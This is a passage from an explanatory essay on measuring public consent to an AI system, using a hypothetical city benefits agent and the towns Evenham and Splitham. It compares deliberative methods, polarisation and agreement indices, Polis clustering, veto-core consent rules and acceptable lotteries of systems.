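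Requiring all nine members to agree is a demanding test. If each independently had a 90% chance of accepting an idea, all nine would accept it only 39% of the time without any persuasion. Ideas that pass are likely to be widely acceptable, so the method is good for finding proposals. It is less useful for measuring national support for them, because members agreed after a discussion that the rest of the population missed. Government and legislators must decide separately whether to give a proposal legal force.

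Company forums have even less force. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) announced a further deliberation on AI agents for autumn 2025, with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal taking part. Siu, who helps run the Stanford lab, expects it to inform products and industry standards, but also argues that "voluntary experiments aren't enough".

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, as the political theorist Landemore recalled in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). A model trained on those principles gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one. Yet when Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, a small internal team had written it, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts.

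Deliberation seems to change people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which participants learned facts, moved towards more moderate views and became more willing to accept outcomes they disliked. They also explain that the method stays small because it needs trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payment for participants. Repeating this every six months would be expensive, and the city would need new members each time, because people who have already deliberated no longer resemble their neighbours.

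### Everyone who wants to, or everyone who can vote

Online platforms avoid the limit on the number of participants. Polis, for example, groups participants by how they respond to one another's statements. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question. But summaries tend to lose uncommon views. In Weinberg's hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, and the software merges them into a general category or drops them. In the housing case, claimants' comments could be lost in the same way.

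Landemore proposes using AI companies' reach to ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Several AI models would then draft a global constitution from the answers. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, and ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users.

Landemore concedes that a document based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this. Her reply works better for a draft that people can amend than for a permission that takes effect at once. People who refuse to use AI, and who may object to it most strongly, would not be counted. The companies would also be asking their own customers about their own products. Landemore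 compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but gains influence over decades. Such a document could guide those who write an agreement condition, but it could not force anyone to switch off a system.

Everyone on the electoral roll may vote in a referendum, and a "yes" in a binding vote comes closer to consent than a reply to a pollster. Weinberg classes referendums with other mass processes that involve more people but in less depth. The city can reduce that problem by having an assembly study the question first. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in 2018. Holding a referendum every six months would be too expensive and would tire voters, so the city could use one to authorise the agent at the start and then use a poll with fixed wording to monitor whether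 agreement lasts.

### What should an assembly decide?

A group of residents who have heard the evidence is well placed to judge how many wrongly refused claims are too many, because the question concerns values and acceptable risk. But finding out why the agent refused 400 valid claims last Tuesday requires specialists who can read the system's logs, and they may have only hours. For more dangerous systems, sharing the technical details with a hundred people could itself create a risk.

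Choosing an emergency response falls between the two, since someone must act quickly but needs the authority to do so. An assembly can set limits in advance. The city's assembly might decide that if the agent wrongly refuses more than 3% of claims in any week, the auditor must suspend it the same day. Engineers would then look for the cause. The assembly could meet again later to judge whether the officials had stayed within their limits, which is also more a question of public norms than of engineering.

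This division of labour is sensible, but technical decisions and value judgements overlap. Engineers make value judgements when they decide what counts as an error, or how bad a fault must be before they report it. Lay people sometimes see technical problems early. Amsterdam's Participation Council warned of discrimination long before the pilot gave the city reason to worry, and an assembly confined to general values would have had no occasion to give that warning. Limits set in advance will also miss some incidents, so officials need a default for those, such as suspending the agent until the assembly can meet.

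Landemore puts more weight on participation: "More people, not fewer, need a say before consequential decisions are made." She, Tang and Andrew Sorota earlier called for a global citizens' assembly, but she now thinks there may be too little time to start with one. Her plan therefore starts with the consultation through AI companies, which would produce a draft within months. People would then test and correct the draft in live online deliberations with AI facilitators. If time allows, national assemblies, referendums and finally a global assembly could ratify or replace the result.

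A process that takes months is still far too slow for an incident that engineers must contain today. But Landemore's questions are about purposes and prohibitions, so her plan doesn't require the public to diagnose faults. People still disagree about how much of AI policy is a matter of purpose. Those who think the main uncertainty is whether a system can be controlled will want experts to have the final word on most decisions, while those who think it is what people want from AI, and how much risk they will bear for it, will leave much more to the assembly.

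### Simulated respondents

A language model can answer a survey in the role of a resident after being given that resident's age, income and past answers. This is attractive because the city could survey 200,000 simulated residents every morning. Enríquez and colleagues note that the cost of running models of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

The accuracy is more doubtful. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with World Values Survey answers from 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, in some cases more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey, and they tended to compress the world's moral diversity. The investigation examined the models' own answers, and a model with detailed information about a particular person may be better at predicting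 that person's answers. The city could check this by withholding some residents' real answers from the model and comparing its predictions with them.

Even a high score on that test could mislead the auditor. Suppose 58% of residents accept the agent, and the model correctly predicts 95% of those who accept it and 85% of those who don't. Its predictions are correct for 91% of residents. But they give an approval share of 61.4%, because the model mistakes more refusals for acceptances than the reverse, and the agent passes a 60% threshold that it should have failed. Simulating more residents would not help, since the error does not come from sample size.

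Simulated residents also don't reflect new events until someone updates the model. If the agent wrongly stopped a thousand rent payments last week, the tenants would know at once, but the simulation's answers would stay the same until that update. Simulated residents are more useful before the survey, when the city can cheaply test several wordings on them and then put the best one to real people.

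## Numbers that summarise disagreement

Once the auditor has people's answers, someone has to turn them into a number that the council can compare with a threshold. The simplest is the share of people who approve, but this share can be the same in places where people disagree in very different ways.

Imagine two towns, Evenham and Splitham, each with 50 people north of a river and 50 south of it.

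| Town | North, accept the agent | South, accept the agent | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenham | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Splitham | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60% |

A 60% threshold lets the agent run in both towns. Objectors are spread throughout Evenham, while in Splitham most people in the south object but the north outvotes them. If most claimants in Splitham live in the south, the agent's mistakes will fall mainly on people who never accepted it. The approval share doesn't show where objectors live, how strongly people feel, or what they think of the alternatives.

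### Comparing people's rankings

The towns could bring in the alternatives by asking everyone to rank the three arrangements from the earlier example: the agent decides every claim, the agent and caseworkers share the work, or caseworkers decide every claim. Suppose people answer as follows.

| Ranking, best first | Evenham | Splitham |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, shared, caseworkers | 30 | 60 |
| Agent, caseworkers, shared | 10 | 0 |
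| Shared, agent, caseworkers | 20 | 0 |
| Shared, caseworkers, agent | 10 | 0 |
| Caseworkers, agent, shared | 20 | 0 |
| Caseworkers, shared, agent | 10 | 40 |

In both towns, the 60 people who accept the agent are the ones who rank it above caseworkers.

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options they put in opposite order. Between "agent, shared, caseworkers" and its reverse, the distance is 3, the maximum for three options. *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2012) studies ways of combining such comparisons into one measure of a group's cohesiveness, or how similar its members' preferences are. Average tau is the fraction of comparisons on which two people agree, averaged over all pairs of people. For any two of the arrangements, 60 people in each town prefer one and 40 prefer the other, so 2,550 of the 4,950 pairs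 of people agree. Average tau is therefore about 0.52 in both towns.

Average sigma starts from the options instead. For options *x* and *y* in a group of *n* people, it takes

|number who prefer *x* − number who prefer *y*| / *n*

and averages this over all pairs of options. Both towns score 0.20.

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz also correct average tau so that doubling a population, with the same mix of rankings, leaves the score unchanged. For a group with an even number of people, the corrected version averages the squared gaps, which gives 0.04 here. If every 60–40 majority grew to 80–20, a city could report that agreement had tripled, using average sigma (from 0.20 to 0.60), or that it had risen ninefold, using corrected tau (from 0.04 to 0.36).

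Neither figure can serve as an agreement condition by itself. Both satisfy the neutrality axiom, which means that swapping the options' labels leaves the score unchanged. A town where everyone ranks the agent last and caseworkers first therefore gets the maximum score of 1, as does a town where everyone ranks them the other way round. A rule that required only high cohesiveness would permit the agent in a town that unanimously rejected it.

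### Two camps or many opinions

Splitham has two camps with opposite rankings and Evenham has all six possible rankings, yet they get the same cohesiveness score. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz acknowledge this limitation of their measures, which give the lowest possible score both to a population spread evenly over every ranking and to one split equally between two opposite rankings. They note that the split population could be considered more cohesive, because each half is united, or more polarised and so more prone to conflict.

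Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, separate these ideas. Their agreement index is the same quantity as average sigma. To measure polarisation, they ask how much better two compromise rankings would fit the population than one. Let *κ*<sub>1</sub> be the smallest possible total distance between everyone's ranking and a single compromise ranking. Let *κ*<sub>2</sub> be the smallest total with two compromise rankings, where each person's distance runs to the nearer one. With *n* people and *m* options,

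polarisation = 2(*κ*<sub>1</sub> − *κ*<sub>2</sub>) / (*n* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2).

In both towns the best single compromise ranking is "agent, shared, caseworkers", and *κ*<sub>1</sub> is 120. Adding a second compromise ranking reduces the total to 0 in Splitham, because each camp gets its preferred ranking, but only to 60 in Evenham. Polarisation is therefore 0.80 in Splitham and 0.40 in Evenham.

The diversity index also uses three, four and more compromise rankings. It adds *κ*<sub>1</sub> + *κ*<sub>2</sub>/2 + *κ*<sub>3</sub>/3 and so on, then divides by *n* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2. Evenham scores 0.56 and Splitham 0.40, so Evenham is more diverse, though less polarised. Finding the best compromise rankings is easy with three options but soon becomes impractical with more, so Faliszewski and colleagues rely on approximations. They tested the indices on simulated elections with 8 candidates and 96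 voters.

Another measure, divisiveness, can show which option splits people. According to *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026), it detects splits that the agreement index misses. It compares an option's average position among people who prefer it to some alternative with its average position among those who prefer the alternative. In Splitham, people who prefer the agent to the shared arrangement put the agent two places higher, on average, than people who prefer the shared arrangement. In Evenham, the difference is about 1.2 places.

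The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a polarisation index in 1994 that works with groups rather than rankings. Let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the fraction of people in group *i*, and *d<sub>ij</sub>* the distance between the views of groups *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. One version of the index is

*P* = 4 × the sum of *n<sub>i</sub>*² *n<sub>j</sub>* *d<sub>ij</sub>* over all pairs of groups, each pair taken in both orders.

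The factor of 4 scales the measure so that two equal, completely opposed groups score 1. The square reflects the idea that people in a large group have more allies, which makes a conflict sharper. Four equal groups, all completely opposed to one another, score 0.75. Without the square, they would score higher than the two groups.

*P* depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are north and south, and a group's view is the share of its members who accept the agent, the distance and *P* are both 0 in Evenham and 0.8 in Splitham. But if the groups are the people who accept the agent and the people who don't, *P* is 0.96 in both towns. The zero also understates the disagreement in Evenham, where 40 of 100 people object, because the index treats everyone in a group as alike and each half of Evenham is divided.

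### Multiplying the groups' answers

On the online platform Polis, participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. For each group of participants, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the groups' estimates to get a measure of acceptance that takes groups into account. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes this measure as a protection against the "tyranny of the majority".

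Without any adjustment, Evenham scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and Splitham scores 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20. Polis adds 1 to each group's agreements and 2 to its votes, so that a group with no votes counts as 50% agreement instead of causing a division by zero. The adjusted scores are about 0.36 and 0.21.

Group size barely affects the product, so a small group can block a statement. Suppose 95 people in a town of 100 accept the agent, and the other 5, who form a separate group, all reject it. The adjusted score is 0.14. A town split into two equal groups, with 40% of each accepting the agent, scores 0.16, so it ranks higher even though far fewer people accept the agent.

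*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a simpler measure to choose statements for a draft policy. Its "max-min bridging agreement" is the agreement rate of the group that agrees least, and the paper favours statements with the highest such rate. Evenham scores 0.60 and Splitham 0.20. The number is easy to explain to the public, but it depends only on the least favourable group. Splitham would still score 0.20 if support in the north fell from 100% to 20%.

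### Where the groups come from

The river determined the towns' groups, but Polis works out its groups from the votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe the procedure in *Polis* (2021). The software codes "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. If a participant never saw a statement, it fills in that statement's average vote. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together, and divides them into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It tries two to five groups and chooses the number that makes the groups most compact and clearly separated.

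Multiplying the groups' acceptance rates gives a score that depends on the number of groups. If every group accepts the agent at 60%, the score is 0.36 with two groups, 0.22 with three and 0.08 with five, although nobody's opinion has changed. A city could bring each score back to 0.60 by taking the square root for two groups, the cube root for three and so on, but the results would still depend on who was in which group.

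In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Where the number of groups was recorded, Polis had reported two in about three-quarters of conversations. Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different result in 42, higher in 33 and lower in 9. The results differ because Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result, so the order of the votes can affect the final groups. The published data don't include those intermediate steps, and Gelauff could not reproduce Polis's groups from them.

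Gelauff does not consider the recalculated numbers more correct than the original ones. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* also accepts that there is no single right way to find groups. This matters little when organisers use Polis to explore opinion, but it would be a serious fault in a legal trigger, because the auditor could not check the figure used to switch the agent off.

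A city could avoid the problem by fixing the groups in advance, for instance as claimants and everyone else. But fixed groups can miss an unexpected division, such as one between people who trust the council and people who don't. Between surveys, the city could use clustering to look for such divisions, and change the official groups only by a separate decision.

### Strong feelings and missing answers

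The measures also differ in how they deal with people who feel strongly and people who give no clear answer.

| Measure | Strength of feeling | "Don't know" or no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval share | No effect | Lowers the share if the city includes these people in the total |
| Average tau and average sigma | Only the order of the options matters | Need complete rankings, so the city must drop or fill in the others |
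| Esteban–Ray index | Matters if the distances come from a rating scale | Everyone included needs a position |
| Polis's product | No effect | A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does; a statement the person never saw has no effect |

Suppose ten of the objectors in each half of Evenham are undecided and pass instead. If the city counts passes in the total, each half still has 30 agreements out of 50, and the product remains 0.36. If the city leaves them out, each half has 30 out of 40, and the product rises to 0.56. Treating a pass like a refusal makes sense if permission requires a clear yes, but it makes less sense as a description of disagreement, because the twenty undecided people don't form an opposing group. The choice can matter a lot in practice, since half of the participants in Gelauff's data passed on at least 9.5% of their first-session votes, and one in ten passed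 on at least 47%.

Rating scales can capture strength of feeling. If Splitham's supporters rate the agent 6 out of 10 and its opponents rate it 5, an index based on those ratings shows mild disagreement, whereas ratings of 10 and 1 show strong disagreement. But one person's 6 may be another's 8, so a difference in ratings may only reflect how people use the scale.

### Why the choice is political

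| Measure | Evenham | Splitham |
|---|---|---|
| Approval share | 60% | 60% |
| Average sigma (agreement index) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Polarisation, from rankings | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Diversity, from rankings | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Esteban–Ray, north and south | 0 | 0.80 |
| Esteban–Ray, accept and don't accept | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Polis's product, north and south, unadjusted | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Lowest group's agreement rate | 0.60 | 0.20 |

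The measures can also rank the towns in opposite orders. If five more people in the south of Splitham accept the agent, its approval share rises to 65%, above Evenham's 60%. But Splitham's product rises only to 0.30, still below Evenham's 0.36. A council that wanted the agent to run in Splitham would prefer the approval share, and the agent's opponents would prefer the product.

In the city from the earlier sections, 30% of claimants and 65% of other adults accept the agent, so the overall approval share just passes the 60% threshold. But the product of the two groups' approval shares is only 0.195, lower than Splitham's. Under the product, one claimant's change of mind moves the score almost twenty times as much as another resident's. This is a much stronger weighting than the stake-based one, where the agent lost its permission at a factor of 1.5. Someone who thinks claimants deserve special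 protection may welcome this, but someone who thinks every resident should count equally has good reason to object.

Technical comparisons help show what a measure does. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) compares a new polarisation measure with five others on all of the about 4.6 million ways that 100 people can spread over a five-point scale, and checks the new measure against experts' judgments. Experts may well agree that Splitham is more polarised than Evenham, but whether the south should therefore be able to stop the agent depends on how far a majority may overrule a united minority. The city should decide that before anyone sees the survey results, since afterwards both sides will know which measure favours them.

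### How people disagree about AI's behaviour

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measured approval separately on each side of 20 political issues. Its 7,434 participants each read four AI responses and rated each one on seven statements about whether they approved of it. On every issue, at least one response had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides. The best responses on school vouchers and constitutional protection of hate speech reached 0.70 on both sides, but high approval from both sides was harder to achieve on abortion and healthcare.

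People who disagree about abortion may therefore still accept the same AI response about it. This is encouraging for conditions on how a system behaves, because requiring both sides to approve need not rule out every response. But the scores come from rating scales, so a score of 0.60 does not necessarily mean that 60% of people approved. The participants also judged single responses, and someone could find a response fair without wanting an AI system to decide their benefits.

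Agreement seems harder to find on which values an AI system should follow. In *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) ran Polis conversations about AI with roughly 1,000 people, on a grant from OpenAI. In an international discussion of priorities for governing AI, 307 of 389 statements (79%) had at least 70% agreement. A narrower discussion was about whether an AI system should adapt its responses to local culture and law on topics such as women's rights. Only 2 of 51 statements in the youth group reached 70%, compared with 43 of 75 in the Taiwanese group. The statement that tools like ChatGPT should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries drew 144 agreements and 106 disagreements.

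The narrower question probably explains part of the drop, but different people answered it, and many participants had volunteered. The 70% figure is an approval share, so, as in the two towns, it doesn't show how approval is split between groups. With two groups of equal size, a statement reaches 70% if everyone in one group agrees but only 40% of the other does.

Even a measure designed to detect such camps needs suitable data. In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026), Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues adapted the three indices to yes-or-no votes on many options. They found particularly low polarisation in Polis conversations and suggested that participants may share a "search for ground truth". Participants may also look united partly because Polis rarely shows them statements that many of them would reject. Gelauff calculated that when Polis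 chooses what to show next, its usual formula gives a statement with ten agreements 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements.

Indices for yes-or-no votes can also give very different scores to the same votes. If 60 people each approve a different one of 60 proposals, an index that averages the gap between approvals and disapprovals for each proposal gives 0.97, near-perfect agreement, because 59 of the 60 people reject each proposal. An index based on the correlation between people's votes gives 0. Faliszewski and colleagues think the high score might be reasonable in a parliament, where voting against a proposal means opposing it. In a city's participatory budget, where residents choose a few projects to fund, leaving a project unticked may only mean that they liked another one more.

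## Rules that turn individual acceptance into collective consent

In both Evenham and Splitham, 60% of people accept the agent, but only Splitham's objectors form a united camp. A council that wants to protect such a camp without letting every small group block everything must decide how large and how united a group has to be, and how much it may block. Dong and colleagues turn these decisions into exact rules.

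In this model, people report both how much they value each option and which ones they accept. Because several options can receive collective consent, the council chooses among them later, and each has to be defensible on its own.

Dong and colleagues give three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a united minority, or a clearly better option exists. They also want the rule to be accountable, so that whenever it excludes an option, the council can name the people or rival options responsible.

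### Too little support

The city's 60% rule is a threshold rule. Dong and colleagues prove that only threshold rules meet four conditions: the decision on each option doesn't depend on the other options, all people are treated alike, two options are treated alike when everyone values them equally, and an option never loses permission because one more person accepts it. A city that wants to judge the agent purely on its own record can therefore choose the threshold but not the type of rule.

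A threshold rule gives no protection to minorities below a certain size. Dong and colleagues measure this protection as veto power, the share of options that a group of a given size can block whatever everyone else says. With 100 people and a 60% threshold, a group of 41 has 100% veto power, but a group of 40 has none because any option the other 60 accept will pass.

### A cost to a united minority

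In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed making veto power proportional, so that a quarter of the people could block a quarter of the options. He also showed that a rule can't give groups more power than this without sometimes blocking every option. Moulin's rule uses only rankings. Dong and colleagues adapt it into the disapproval veto core, under which nobody can help block an option they accept.

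Take an option and a group of *s* people out of *n*, all of whom reject it. Let *b* be the share of all options that every member of the group prefers to it. The group blocks the option if

*b* > 1 − *s*/*n*.

An option receives consent if no group blocks it.

In Splitham, the 40 objectors all prefer both of the other arrangements to the agent. Their *b* is 2/3, which is above 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so they block the agent. Evenham also has 40 objectors, but the only arrangement they all prefer to the agent is caseworkers, so their *b* is 1/3. Twenty of them rank the agent last, but a group of 20 needs a *b* above 0.8 to block it. The agent therefore receives consent in Evenham but not in Splitham, although its approval share is the same in both.

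One way to picture the rule is to give everyone an equal budget for removing options. With 100 people and ten options, removing one option uses up ten people's budgets. To block an option, a group needs enough combined budget to remove it and every other option that any member likes no better, because otherwise that member could be left with something at least as bad.

Dong and colleagues prove that this is the least a rule can block if it meets the following conditions. The rule must identify the groups responsible for each exclusion and assess each group using only its own members' views. It must give a minority its proportional share of the veto when the majority has exactly opposite preferences. A block must also stand if a member comes to accept more of the rival options, or to prefer more of them to the blocked one.

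The disapproval veto core can permit options that hardly anyone accepts. If everyone ranks the same option first but finds nothing on the list acceptable, no group prefers anything to that option, so it passes with an approval share of zero. The rule also protects no minority when the list has only two options, such as the agent and caseworkers. A group's *b* is then at most 1/2, so only a majority can block.

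### Weighing objectors against supporters

One remedy is to double everyone's budget. A majority can then block anything it rejects, so every permitted option has at least 50% approval. But small groups can also block twice as much as before.

The approval-weighted veto core avoids this by comparing the objectors with the people who accept the option, instead of with the whole population. If *a* people accept it, a group of *s* objectors blocks it when

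*s*/*a* > 1 − *b*.

The rule also blocks any option that nobody accepts.

Suppose the city considers ten versions of the agent, and 75 of 100 residents accept one of them. The other 25 reject it, and all rank the same seven versions above it. Majority approval permits this version. So does the disapproval veto core, because *b*, the share of versions the 25 all prefer, is 0.7, and a group that size can block only if *b* is above 0.75. The approval-weighted veto core blocks it, because the ratio of objectors to accepters, 25/75 or about 0.33, exceeds 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

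To block this version, the objectors need a veto budget large enough to rule out three versions: this one and the two they like no better. Their budget covers two and a half under the disapproval veto core and three and a third under the approval-weighted veto core.

The objectors have to be closely united. If three of the 25 ranked one of the seven versions below the disputed one, the group could no longer block it. A united group would need at least 24 objectors to block it.

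Under the disapproval veto core, with or without doubled budgets, a blocked option can become permitted again when one more person who objects to it answers the survey. The new objector makes the group blocking the option a smaller share of the population, but may not rank the options as that group does. The approval-weighted rule also avoids this problem, because a new objector doesn't change the number of people who accept the option.

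However, this rule could raise the city's approval threshold. If the agent and caseworkers are the only options, objectors who prefer caseworkers can block the agent once they make up more than a third of the population. The agent's 61.5% approval, which met the 60% threshold, would then be too low.

On a small panel, the rule can block nearly everything. If twelve stakeholders consider twenty systems, each stakeholder can block the system they rank last, even if the other eleven accept it. Dong and colleagues describe a case with more options than people in which the rule permits nothing, although all but one person accepts nearly every option. They say weaker minority protection might suit such cases.

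The approval guarantee stops at 50%, and Dong and colleagues don't know of a natural rule that gives the same guarantee at two-thirds. The city could add a 60% approval requirement to the approval-weighted rule. But then a group of 40 in 100 could be sure of blocking only about two-thirds of the options, while a group of 41 could be sure of blocking all of them, so part of the sudden jump would return.

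### A clearly better option

The disapproval Smith set is based on comparing options in pairs. Option *x* scores a point against *y* for each person who accepts *x* but not *y*, and for each person who accepts neither but prefers *x*. People who accept both add no points to either. Because these comparisons can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, the set includes every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of wins or ties.

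When everyone accepts at least one option, the set contains exactly the options that everyone accepts, if there are any. If there are none, the result depends on the pairwise scores. In the first section's example of 100 residents, 40 accept "agent" and "shared", 35 accept only "caseworkers", and 25 accept "shared" and "caseworkers". "Shared" beats "agent" by 60 to 0 and "caseworkers" by 40 to 35, so only "shared" receives consent, even though 60 residents accept "caseworkers".

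A margin of 40 to 35 hardly makes an option clearly better. Under the rule, a system can also lose permission because someone has proposed a rival, even if no resident has changed their mind about the system itself. The rule makes sense for choosing the best option but is harder to defend for deciding what is permissible.

A council that wants all three protections can first apply the approval-weighted veto core and then the disapproval Smith set to whatever remains.

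| Rule | Share of options that 10, 25 or 40 people in 100 can block | Guaranteed approval share | Permits only unanimously accepted options, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 0%, 0%, 0% | 50% | No |
| Disapproval veto core | 10%, 25%, 40% | None | No |
| The same with doubled budgets | 20%, 50%, 80% | 50% | No |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 11%, 33%, 67% | 50% | No |
| Disapproval Smith set | 0%, 0%, 0% | None | Yes |
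| Approval-weighted veto core, then disapproval Smith set | 11%, 33%, 67% | 50% | Yes |

### Tests on five sets of data

Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five datasets:

- **Ethical prompts:** people ranked four AI responses to each prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable.
- **Kidney allocation:** 301 people had said how much eight features of a patient should matter, and the researchers used these weights to judge 100 simulated patients at a time.
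- **Moral Machine:** this online experiment asks what self-driving cars should do in moral dilemmas. Each of 137 countries served as one voter on 100 randomly generated policies.
- **Political elections:** voters in surveys had both scored or ranked the candidates and said which ones they approved of.
- **Synthetic elections:** a computer generated 50 voters and five candidates for each.

| Dataset | Cases | Majority approval permitted an option that a minority could block with its proportional veto | Disapproval veto core permitted an option with under 50% approval |
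|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Synthetic elections | 600 | 115 | 347 |

The disapproval veto core sometimes permitted options that almost nobody approved of. The least popular option it permitted had 4% approval in the median political election and 8% in the median kidney case. The approval-weighted veto core had neither kind of failure, which the proofs had already guaranteed. Its least popular permitted option had a median approval of 51% in the kidney cases and 80% for the ethical prompts.

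Adding the disapproval Smith set raised these medians to 96% and 100%. It also left very little choice, often permitting only about one patient out of 100 in the kidney cases.

Majority approval overrode a united minority for about one in six ethical prompts and six in ten kidney cases, but never in the political elections or the Moral Machine cases. Dong and colleagues write in their introduction that rules without a guarantee broke the principle on every dataset, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

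The data also limit conclusions about real decisions. The kidney patients and the Moral Machine policies were random sets of numbers. For the ethical prompts, the researchers counted a person as accepting every response they hadn't flagged, although some people may not have bothered to flag. The researchers also left out prompts where nobody had flagged anything.

In the political surveys, many voters ranked only their favourites, so the researchers had to treat the remaining candidates as tied. Dong and colleagues recommend also asking people for their least preferred options. A city auditor would need to ask for these, because a veto rule depends on the bottom of people's rankings.

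The test of additional objectors used the veto core with doubled budgets. In 56 of the 60 kidney cases and 31 of the 319 ethical prompts, the rule permitted an option that it would have blocked if some of that option's objectors had stayed away.

### Mixtures that suit everyone

An organisation could split its cases between AI systems instead of choosing just one. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) look for a mixture that every stakeholder accepts.

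Each person gives every system a value between 0 and 1 and has a minimum acceptable value, which might be the value they give the present system. They accept a mixture if its average value to them, weighted by each system's share, is at least that minimum. In this example, the mixture gives system A a share of 0.25, system B 0.60 and system C 0.15.

| Person | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Minimum | Value of the mixture |
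|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single system is acceptable to all three people, because person 2 rejects A, person 3 rejects B and person 1 rejects C. But the mixture gives everyone at least their minimum. Its value to person 1, for instance, is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64.

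Sometimes no mixture is acceptable to everyone. If two people each want a different system to have at least a 60% share, the shares would have to add up to at least 120%.

Choo and colleagues assume that the organisation doesn't know anyone's values or minimum. It can only propose a mixture and ask whether a person accepts it. To find out what person 3 needs, it first asks about each system alone. Person 3 rejects A and accepts C, so the organisation then tries mixtures of the two. Person 3 accepts mixtures with a 50%, 25% or 12.5% share of C, but not 6.25%. By repeatedly halving the gap between 6.25% and 12.5%, the organisation finds that the smallest share of C person 3 will accept is exactly 12.5%.

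If people's values and minimums are all in tenths, each search takes at most eight questions. Fully describing what one person accepts takes at most 19 questions for three systems and 82 for ten.

The organisation can avoid asking everyone this much. It proposes a mixture that suits everyone it has fully questioned so far, and asks the others for a yes or no. When someone refuses, it questions that person fully and proposes a new mixture. With *n* people, *m* systems and values in steps of *ε*, the number of questions grows in the worst case in proportion to

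*n*² + *nm* log(1/*ε*).

In a randomised version, the organisation questions small samples and makes people who refused more likely to be in the next one. On average, it needs to question fully only *m*³ log *n* people, up to a constant factor, which is a small fraction when there are many people and few systems. If the organisation can guess who is likely to refuse, it can start with them. A bad guess means asking more questions, but the result is still correct.

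When no mixture works, the method proves it by identifying a few people whose requirements can't all be met. There are never more of these people than there are systems. The organisation then knows to change the systems instead of searching for a compromise that doesn't exist. But the people identified may come under pressure to give in.

Every person must answer at least once, because anyone the organisation skips might reject every mixture. A random sample therefore can't establish unanimous acceptance. Among the city's 200,000 adults, someone would almost certainly reject every mixture, so the method is better suited to a dozen bodies that must all sign off, such as a safety team, a compliance office and a claimants' association.

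If unanimity is not required, the organisation can look for the mixture that the most people accept. Choo and colleagues prove that finding this mixture is NP-hard, even if the organisation knows everyone's values, so no known method is fast on every large case.

### Can a person accept a lottery?

A 25% share for system A could mean that A decides a quarter of all claims, or that the city picks one system at random and keeps it, with a one-in-four chance of picking A. The two are equivalent in the model because their average value is the same, but residents might accept one and refuse the other.

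Choo and colleagues defend averaging as the standard approach in decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. Averaging works well for a compliance office that oversees thousands of claims and cares about total errors, but a claimant has only one claim. Two families with identical claims could receive different decisions because they were randomly assigned to different systems, and the family that was refused may feel that agreeing to the odds did not commit it to accepting the refusal.

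Averaging also leaves the model unable to represent some common objections. Suppose a claimant likes B very much but thinks that no city should ever use A, because A reads private messages. In the model, a large enough share of B always makes up for a small share of A. A person can refuse A however small its share only if they value every system they accept at exactly their minimum.

The questions are also hard to answer reliably. Few people could say whether they would accept C at 12.5% but not at 6.25%, and a mistake can change the outcome. In the three-person example, no mixture that persons 1 and 2 accept gives C more than about 23%. If person 3 consistently insisted on 25% when 12.5% would have been enough, the method would wrongly indicate that no acceptable mixture exists. Choo and colleagues leave the problem of unreliable answers to future work.

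People can meaningfully accept a mixture if they deal with the systems many times or care mainly about overall results. For a single high-stakes decision, the city would do better to propose a definite division, such as B for simple claims and C for disputed ones. Residents could then judge the system that would handle a claim like theirs.

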